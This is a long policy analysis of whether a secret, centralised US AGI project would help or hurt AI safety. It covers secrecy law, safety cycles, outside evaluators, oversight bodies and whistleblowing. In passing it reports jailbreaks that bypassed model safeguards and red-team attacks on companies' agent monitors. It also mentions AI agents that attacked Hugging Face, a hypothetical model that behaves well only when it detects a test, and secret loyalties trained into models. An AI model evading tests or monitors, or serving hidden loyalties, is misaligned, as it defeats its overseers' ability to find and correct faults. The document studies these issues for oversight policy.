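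Forethought can't tell whether a merger would make theft by China less likely. It is more confident that a merger would keep the weights from less capable thieves, who would face better defences and have less reason than China to increase their efforts. Barnett and Scher similarly rate misuse risk as low under a US national project and high under lightly regulated private development. Keeping a dangerous model from terrorists is a serious benefit, but it does little to lengthen the lead over China, and that lead limits T.

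Forethought suggests that the government could instead provide strong security for several projects, or require it. More sites would need protection, but the companies would keep their separate safety teams.

### What American secrecy law could cover

Most American secrecy law does not reach a private company's AI research today, but it would reach a state project's.

The president sets the general rules for classification. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, officials can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its release could damage national security. Scientific and technological information is eligible, but only if it belongs to the government, is under its control or was produced for it. A company's own training method is therefore normally outside the order, but the same method could be covered if a state project or a government contractor developed it. Officials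 may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security, but this rule offers little protection to a project justified entirely by national security.

Special access programs require people to be on an approved list as well as hold the ordinary clearance. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may still have no access to the program, and officials can keep even its existence secret. This arrangement would suit a government that wanted very tight control of an AGI project, but it would also do the most to keep outside safety researchers away.

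Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection with the government. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order blocking *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The act could cover an AI model's answers about nuclear weapon design, and perhaps a model trained on secret weapons data. It does not cover AI research in general, so Congress would need to pass a new law to make training methods secret from the moment they are created.

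Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government did not pay for the work. About 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years. An AI developer can avoid such an order by keeping the method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

### How secrecy changes a safety cycle

In early 2025, the agency that carries out most of the government's background checks took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret clearance case. A project could vet its first employees before work began, so this would not add eight months to every cycle. The delay would matter most when a fault appeared that nobody on the staff understood, because an outside expert who needed a new clearance might arrive after a six-month lead had run out.

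Many experts could not get a security clearance, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. Foreigners with rare skills can receive limited access, up to the Secret level. The research group MacroPolo looked at researchers working in the United States who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Only 37% had taken their first degree in the United States, and 38% had taken it in China. These figures are among the best available, but they are four years old and do not record citizenship. Many of the researchers educated abroad may since have become Americans, but having relatives in China could still slow or prevent their clearance.

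The earlier count can show what losing these people would cost. Let φ be the share of the original researchers who can still examine the results. If each has the same independent chance of noticing a fault, its probability of surviving n cycles becomes

(1 − p)^(φn)

Losing half the researchers is therefore as harmful as losing half the cycles. If p is 0.3, it lowers the chance of catching a mistake in each cycle to 0.16. To break even, secrecy must multiply T by the factor by which it lengthens cycles, divided by φ. If cycles take 50% longer and half the researchers are gone, the project needs three times as many months. The formula probably exaggerates the loss, since researchers with the same training tend to notice the same things, but it may understate the loss if the excluded researchers would have looked where the others don't.

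A government can make exceptions. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that produced the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. But officials would have to make exceptions on a large scale, and many would be for people from the country they most feared.

Compartments restrict information among people who already have clearances. At the highest level in the 2026 RAND study, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is particularly difficult in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Only one of the 20 experts they consulted is listed as an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than how much the restrictions would hinder a laboratory's work.

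Hastings-Woodhouse recommends nearly the opposite for safety work in a state project. Each safety team would follow a different approach, but the teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. With strict compartments, one team could spend weeks on a repair that another had already found useless. That lengthens c, and people outside the two compartments might not notice the wasted work.

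The Manhattan Project came close to a disaster because of secrecy. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know enough about the material to store it safely. Certain arrangements could have started a chain reaction. The plant changed its methods only after someone with access to both sites saw the problem and Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger.

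Compartments would also affect the AI systems that now do much of the research. A coding assistant that can read every team's files may expose one team's secrets to another. The RAND study's fourth level bars AI coding assistants that run outside the organization's own systems. Each compartment might need a separate assistant without access to information about failures found in the others.

Isolated computing also slows the work. Staff have to bring in software and data through checked transfers, and can't quickly send a strange result to an outside specialist. RAND's SL5 rules would forbid engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical failure. Microsoft reportedly spent about 18 months preparing a version of GPT-4 for an isolated network that American intelligence agencies could use.

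Unlike the other rules, isolation contains the AI as well as keeping thieves out. OpenAI's agents could not have attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if their test environment had been physically disconnected from the internet. Isolation is probably the security measure that safety researchers would most want a secret project to keep, even if it means slower cycles.

A project that stopped publishing would lose readers who might find mistakes or suggest fixes. It could also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

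A hypothetical example shows both the gains and the losses from secrecy. A leading project pauses with a six-month lead, which a theft at the start of the pause would erase. Without secrecy, the project works in monthly cycles and has a 0.3 chance of catching the fault in each.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Cycles if no theft | Fault survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security, open research | 50% | 6 | 56% |
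| Strong security for weights, open research | 10% | 6 | 21% |
| Strong security for weights, cycles 50% longer | 10% | 4 | 32% |
| Full secrecy, cycles 50% longer, half the researchers | 10% | 4 | 54% |

Full secrecy is barely better than weak security here, because it loses nearly as much in research as it gains in protection. Guarding only the weights does much better. Open research would let the rival copy the leader's techniques, which are worth 2.4 of the six months by the rough estimate above. The probability that the fault survives would then be about 35% in the second row, still well below the result for full secrecy. Different numbers could reverse the order, especially if the rival had plenty of chips and lacked only ideas.

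### Evidence from earlier secret research

In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied the effects of secrecy orders that the US government placed on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. The orders stopped the patent office from examining the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their work. They were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

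That sudden end let Gross compare areas of technology that had received many orders with areas that had received few. Companies moved their patenting away from the areas with many orders, and the change lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the secret inventions and slowed later inventions that built on them. But the orders seem to have achieved their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

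The study has limits as a guide to AI. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since a company that stopped patenting may have kept its discoveries to itself. The government also chose technologies that mattered to the war, and peacetime demand for some of them may have fallen regardless of secrecy. And Gross measured invention, while the question for T, c and p is how quickly people find and repair dangerous faults. Still, follow-on work slowed, as one would expect if researchers could not learn from each other's results.

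Studies of other interruptions found similar effects. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that when scientific contact between enemy countries collapsed after 1914, scientists who had relied on recent foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals than those who had relied on research from home. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) studied the reverse case, in which American laboratories gained easier access to patented, genetically engineered mice. More researchers began to use the mice, and they explored a wider range of questions. Access to a frontier model may have a similar effect, since newcomers often run tests that its makers had not considered.

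In the early 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government decode them with a warrant. The agency kept the cipher secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device that used the same system and found that users could defeat the government's access. The safeguard relied on a 16-bit check value, which was short enough for a computer to forge by trial and error. An outsider found this basic weakness even though the NSA had some of the world's best cryptographers.

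The Manhattan Project is evidence that secret research can succeed, since it built an atomic bomb in about three years. But it began with published physics, including the discovery of fission, and its leaders could tell from a test explosion whether the bomb worked. Alignment researchers have no comparable test, so they depend more on people who will question a good result.

### Whether safety findings can be published alone

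Current safety research depends heavily on publication and outside access, although no one has measured how heavily. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used models with public weights to find strings of text that bypassed the models' safeguards. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret, so access to the public models helped researchers find faults in the private ones.

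Researchers at several organizations helped find and repair one recent safety fault. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the large companies, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They found the same effect, though often weaker, in models with public weights. OpenAI researchers later traced the fault to patterns inside the model and reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired it. Under strict secrecy, Betley's group would not have had access to GPT-4o, and OpenAI might not have known to look for the fault.

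Supporters of a secret project can reply that it could publish its safety findings and classify only what makes its systems more capable. This has worked for some narrow problems. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, described a filter they had built together to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Government experts supplied the warning signs without publishing weapon designs, and the company planned to share the approach with other developers.

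Safety findings are harder to separate from capability findings when they concern how to train a model. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. It also makes them far more useful. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had more than 100 times as many weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this technique as an example of a secret worth stealing, because it would have improved both the alignment and the usefulness of every later model the thief trained. A classification officer could reasonably have marked it as either a safety finding or a capability finding.

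Publishing a repair while hiding the reason for it also causes problems. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened the standard against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Users of the standard were safer, but designers elsewhere did not know what to guard against, and in the 1980s a Japanese company published a cipher that was weak against the same attack. Academics rediscovered the method only around 1990. Before then, outsiders suspected for years that the unexplained changes gave the NSA a hidden way in.

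How well separation works thus depends on the type of finding:

- Tests for a known kind of bad behaviour are fairly easy to publish, since they explain what to look for and reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Publishing them could still help a developer train a model to pass.
- Descriptions of a fault are harder, because a convincing account may have to show what the secret model can do.
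- Repairs that change training are the hardest, because they often improve the model in other ways too.

Delaying publication could help with the last two. According to the 2026 RAND study, some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers them or something better replaces them, while others stay valuable for years. A project could publish the short-lived ones soon after finding them. The long-lived ones create the main conflict between secrecy and research, because a repair that stays useful to rivals for years is also likely to stay useful to every other safety team.

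Officials making these decisions would face more pressure to withhold findings than to release them. An officer who releases a capability secret may lose their career, while few people will ever hear about a safety finding that was withheld. A rule could require safety findings to be released after a fixed period unless a named official gave written reasons for withholding them. This would at least make someone responsible for the delay, but it would work only if people with technical knowledge could challenge those reasons, and a special access program might have very few such people.

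## Which outside checks would still reach a state project

Outsiders can also find a developer's faults, or force it to admit them, which raises p, the chance of catching a fault in each safety cycle. At the end of 2026, many kinds of outsiders examine the leading AI companies. Most have no legal power over the companies, and those that do would have much less over a classified federal project.

| Check | What it can compel from a company | Reach over a classified federal project |
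|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluators, including embedded ones | Nothing beyond what the company has agreed to | Only if the project invites and clears them |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Nothing, since the Accord is voluntary | None, unless the project adopts similar rules |
| US and British government testers | Nothing, since their agreements are voluntary | Only if the US government wants them there |
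| The EU's AI Office | Documents, access to models, fines, withdrawal from the EU market | None over purely military or national security uses |
| Audit and transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois | Safety disclosures and incident reports | None over federal agencies without Congress's consent, doubtful over contractors |
| Courts | Documents, testimony, damages | Limited by immunity and state secrets |
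| Investors and customers | Nothing, though they can take their money elsewhere | None |
| Rival companies | Nothing, though they can test released models | Foreign rivals only, if the project releases anything |

### Evaluators who work by invitation

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has no right to enter a company. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the test before publication. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for such work, but companies provide the access.

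METR reports that two exercises arising from these invitations uncovered new weaknesses. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October another three-week exercise, with a colleague from the safety organization Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring systems in the same way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator who sees four companies can notice that one lacks a safeguard the others use, a comparison that would be impossible after a merger.

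Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the promise to embed evaluators. It announced on 15 October that six METR researchers had desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged communications or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR remove information in a few predefined categories but can't veto publication, and that METR may say publicly if it thinks a cut was unjustified.

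Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But METR stays with Anthropic's permission, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

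OpenAI's version is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named METR and three other organizations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
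- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

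The White House Accord adds little to this so far. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the signatories have until 31 December to hire auditors, and that OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify and enforce. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for the companies' word.

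Government testers also depend on developers' consent. The American centre, now called CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such agreements as voluntary. In six hours of expert work, the British institute, AISI, found a jailbreak that got around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI was unable to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). No independent tester therefore checked the repair, which is the last step of the safety cycle.

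A state project could invite all these people if they had clearances. CAISI would be the easiest to bring in because it is already part of the government, though its staff would answer to the same president as the project. Bringing in AISI would require an agreement between the American and British governments, for which their 1958 treaty on sharing nuclear weapons information is a precedent.

Publication would be the harder problem. Anthropic has a few categories of information it can remove, all fixed in advance. In a classified project, officials would decide what was secret, and an evaluator who published anyway could go to prison.

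### Laws that stop at the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Illinois also has its own law.

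None of these states could enforce its law against a federal agency, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and a state can't regulate the federal government without clear permission from Congress. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not require a postal driver to have a state driving licence.

Congress can waive the federal government's immunity from state fines. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past waste violations at its Fernald uranium plant. Later that year Congress changed the law so that states could fine federal sites over hazardous waste. It could do the same for AI incidents, but members who wanted a secret project would have little reason to let 50 states inspect it.

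The position of private contractors is less certain. A state can often apply its ordinary laws to them, but not if those laws interfere with the federal work. Ordering a contractor to tell California about a fault in a secret model would almost certainly interfere. The federal government has been resisting state AI laws even where they apply only to private companies. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Moore & Van Allen's *White House Executive Order* (2025) explains.

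The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body now examining general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American state project also sold a version of its model to European businesses, the AI Office could examine that version, but not a model that never left a secure American data centre.

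Courts can force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case may reveal more about OpenAI's safety practices than several rounds of voluntary assessment.

A similar case against the federal government would probably fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests sued over the government's failure to protect or warn them, and some won damages in 1984. An appeals court reversed the award in 1987 because it considered the safety decisions policy judgements. A court might well view a decision about how long to test an AI system the same way.

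The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a trial if disclosure would harm national security. It comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilian engineers who died when an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows asked for the accident report, but the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, and the justices did not read it themselves. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. A judge might defer in the same way to an official who claimed that a model's test results were secret.

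Investors, customers and rivals affect a private developer's income, though they have no legal power to inspect it. An investor can refuse to fund a company that seems reckless, and a customer can leave after a bad failure. But taxpayers can't withdraw their money from a federal project, and agencies that use its models may have no other supplier.

### What would take their place

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the official bodies that could examine a state project. Each large federal agency has an inspector general, who can demand its records, subpoena outside information and receive complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general would probably cover a project run through defence contracts. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, and their reports become public within 60 days, without the secret parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress,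 and in 2021 it reviewed Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either body has the technical expertise to test a project's safety methods. She suggests a special inspector general for the project alone, with staff who understand AI. Congress created a similar office for reconstruction in Afghanistan.

Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have weaker powers over secret work. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's audit of sensitive intelligence or operational matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. The GAO can sue an agency for records, except records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in one night in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful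 but did not order the inspectors general reinstated.

Congress has more power than either body because it can cut off the project's funding. Members of the intelligence and armed services committees can also question officials in secret. But for the most closely held special access programs, the defence secretary may inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those eight people, with few technical staff, would then have to judge whether the project is safe.

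Politicians may also decide not to ask about a secret project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wartime waste, began asking about the Manhattan Project's spending. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that the project was secret and important, and Truman agreed to drop the matter.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an audit team inside the project to attack its safety methods, modelled on a team at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's alignment techniques could fail. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step. Both would work alongside a board with the power to halt development. Internal teams can see more than any visitor, but they depend on the project's leaders for their budgets and promotions.

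### What happened in the nuclear weapons complex

The American nuclear complex is the closest precedent for a secret, dangerous technology under government control. A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In 1965 the commission's researchers updated its published 1957 estimate of the damage from the worst possible reactor accident and found that the larger reactors then planned could do far more damage. The commission did not publish the new estimate, and released the papers only in 1973.

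Congress voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons. Most of the weapons sites therefore continued to oversee their own safety.

In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine, probably to help the military learn to detect Soviet plants. People living nearby did not find out until 1986.

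Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, more than 40 years after the weapons sites opened. The president appoints up to five members with expertise in nuclear safety, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to give the board access to its sites and respond to its recommendations.

The board found serious faults that the department had failed to correct. In 1994 it warned that plutonium and other dangerous materials, left in tanks and ageing containers when weapons production stopped, could become imminent hazards within two or three years. The department accepted the board's recommendation, but much of the work was late, so the board issued another in 2000. In 2009 the board concluded that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site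 to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted that recommendation too.

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't fine anyone, order a repair or close a building, and the energy secretary may reject its advice. If it finds an imminent or severe threat, it can take the matter to the president, who decides. It also has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves. An AI board with similar limits might be able to inspect the data centres but not judge the models.

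In 2018 the department also issued an order restricting which sites, documents and staff the board could reach. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year. That remedy depended on members of Congress hearing about the order and caring enough to act.

The earlier count can illustrate the value of a board whose advice is not binding. Take the invented secret project, which completes four cycles and has a 0.2 chance of catching a fault in each. Suppose that a board independently has another 0.2 chance of finding the fault, and that the project acts on half of what the board finds. Then

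p = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

and the chance that the fault survives falls from 41% to 27%. If the project had to act on everything the board found, p would be 0.36 and the fault would survive with probability 17%. Even weak oversight helps a good deal in this example, but only because the board looks for faults the project's own staff have missed.

Outside law enforcement sometimes reached the weapons sites as well. In 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Radiation and chemical waste leave physical evidence in soil and water, but a hidden goal in an AI model leaves no evidence outside the building until the model acts on it.

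### Whether cleared inspectors could do better

Supporters of a state project can fairly reply that the checks on AI companies are weak. The strongest evaluators work by invitation and see only what the companies choose to show them. Congress could give inspectors of a state project a legal right of access to all training records, test results and staff, a right that no evaluator of a private company now has.

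Cleared experts could also test for dangers that outsiders may not legally study. A tester has to know which answers are correct to find out whether a model helps someone design a nuclear weapon, and much of that knowledge is secret, so Anthropic needed government experts to build its nuclear filter. Specialists in biological weapons and state hacking have similar knowledge they can't share with a nonprofit.

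A merger might remove one reason for withholding information from outside evaluators. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work for other companies. A state project with no domestic competitors would have no commercial secrets to protect from them. It would still have to guard against foreign spies, but security clearances exist to deal with that risk.

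These advantages mainly concern misuse. As far as is known, governments have no secret knowledge that would help testers tell whether a model is hiding its goals. The people who know most about that problem work at AI companies, universities and small nonprofits. To get better tests, a state project would have to persuade many of them to accept security clearances and restrictions on publishing.

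### The loss of rivals and Forethought's verdict

If AI developers merged into one state project, most of the people who could recognize a serious fault in a frontier system would have the same employer. Forethought thinks this would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Inspectors can replace some of the skill, but they lack a rival's commercial reason to keep looking for faults, since they keep their jobs even if they find none.

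This matters most for secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Forethought expects a single project could more easily install them unnoticed. The count of safety cycles assumes the developer wants to fix the system's faults. But project leaders who had ordered a secret loyalty would not want it fixed, so extra months would not help. Someone outside the leaders' control would have to find it.

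Without competing developers, the project would also have more resources and no commercial reason to sell its best systems. It could keep those for itself and leave everyone else with much weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since one president would have to deal with all of those companies. Forethought thinks these changes would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps permanently.

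A well-designed project could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publishing its risk assessments, and accepting legal limits on activities such as lobbying. Forethought suggests one version that would carry out only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would still leave outsiders something to examine.

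Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because officials can reverse a policy, while a company with rivals has to keep selling its products to survive. It has not seen a plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. It judges centralization "probably net bad", mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

It presents this view as very uncertain. The view could be wrong about regulation, security or China's response, and someone might design better checks. Centralization might also be inevitable, and then the only useful work would be making the project a good one.

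The verdict also depends on how likely AI takeover is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledges that many others put it higher. Greenblatt's estimates go as high as 75%. Someone who accepts the higher figures could share all of Forethought's fears about concentrated power and still want a single project if it gave researchers enough extra cycles. That person would also have to explain why a project with so few outsiders would use those cycles well.

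Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than the number of projects. A state project with binding inspections might be safer than several companies under rules that waste their safety teams' time. But either arrangement needs a competent government to work well, so a government that regulates companies badly would probably run its own project badly too.

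## Whistleblowing on a classified project

Inspectors look for faults that a project's staff have missed. A whistleblower more often reports a fault that colleagues already know about and managers have ignored or hidden. Let s be the chance in each safety cycle that staff notice a fault, and a the chance that managers then act on it. If they don't, let w be the chance that someone reports it over their heads, and e the chance that the report forces a repair. Then

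p = s × [a + (1 − a) × w × e]

Suppose that in the invented secret project, which has four cycles, staff notice the fault with probability 0.4 in each cycle and managers act on it half the time. Without whistleblowers, the chance of repair in each cycle, p, is 0.2, and the fault survives all four with probability 41%, as before. If someone always reports an ignored fault and half of those reports lead to a repair, the probability of survival falls to 24%. If fear silences three in four of the people who would have reported it, the probability is 36%. Legal protection mainly raises w, the chance that someone reports an ignored fault, while e, the chance that a report leads to a repair, depends on the powers of whoever receives it.

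### What a company employee can do

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects any employee who tells the authorities that a company has broken it, for example by failing to disclose a serious incident. A smaller group is also protected when reporting dangers that don't involve breaking any law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most people whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide.

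The danger an employee reports must involve a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who found signs of a hidden goal in a model might struggle to show that it could lead to an incident of that size.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. A company with monthly safety cycles could complete three between board updates. California's law lets employees who win a retaliation case recover their lawyers' fees, and it bars contracts that would block protected reports. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when danger is imminent. Outside evaluators have no protection under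 it either. Changes to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Federal law has no equivalent yet. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report what they reasonably believe to be a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have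 to reintroduce it. AIWI has proposed that the bill also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

Companies used to silence people more directly, through contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees then demanded a "right to warn" the public. The practice may continue, since *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, still refers to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. Sayidali and colleagues also describe an OpenAI safety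 executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied that the two were connected and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with concerns of their own may well assume she lost her job for objecting.

An employee can also resign and say why. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested. He wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 115 million views within hours, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a broader response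 in Congress than earlier warnings from AI company staff received.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would do later. A warning like his may increase T if it persuades people to slow down, but it identifies no particular fault for engineers to repair. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed more specific warnings from employees, about weak oversight of model testing, to keep releases on schedule.

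### One engineer, three employers

Suppose an engineer on a classified AGI project finds that its newest model behaves well only when it detects a test. Her manager records the result as a measurement error, and the next, larger training run starts in six weeks. Who employs her determines whom she may tell and what happens if her manager punishes her for telling them.

| Her employer | Who may hear the secret details | Who decides a retaliation complaint | Access to a court |
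|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency, such as the Department of Energy | Managers, the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, Congress in some cases | The Merit Systems Protection Board | Appeal only, no jury |
| A contractor | Cleared managers and contract officials, the inspector general, others only if they may lawfully receive secrets | The agency head, after the inspector general investigates | Yes, with a jury |
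| An intelligence agency | Managers, the inspector general, the intelligence committees | Her own agency, with possible review by a panel of inspectors general | Essentially none |

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects her because she works for a civilian agency. If her information were not secret, the act would generally protect her even if she told a newspaper, which is more than SB 53 offers. Because it is secret, she has to report it to official recipients. She can tell Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods.

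The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblowers' cases, has 45 days to decide whether her warning deserves an investigation. If it does, her department investigates itself and normally has another 60 days to report. That report could arrive nine weeks after the training run began. The office's independence is also uncertain, because Trump dismissed its head in February 2025 and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect.

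The act excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies by name. The president can exclude any other unit whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president who placed the AGI project in such a unit could end its staff's protection under the act without asking Congress, but he would have to exclude the unit before anyone punished the whistleblower.

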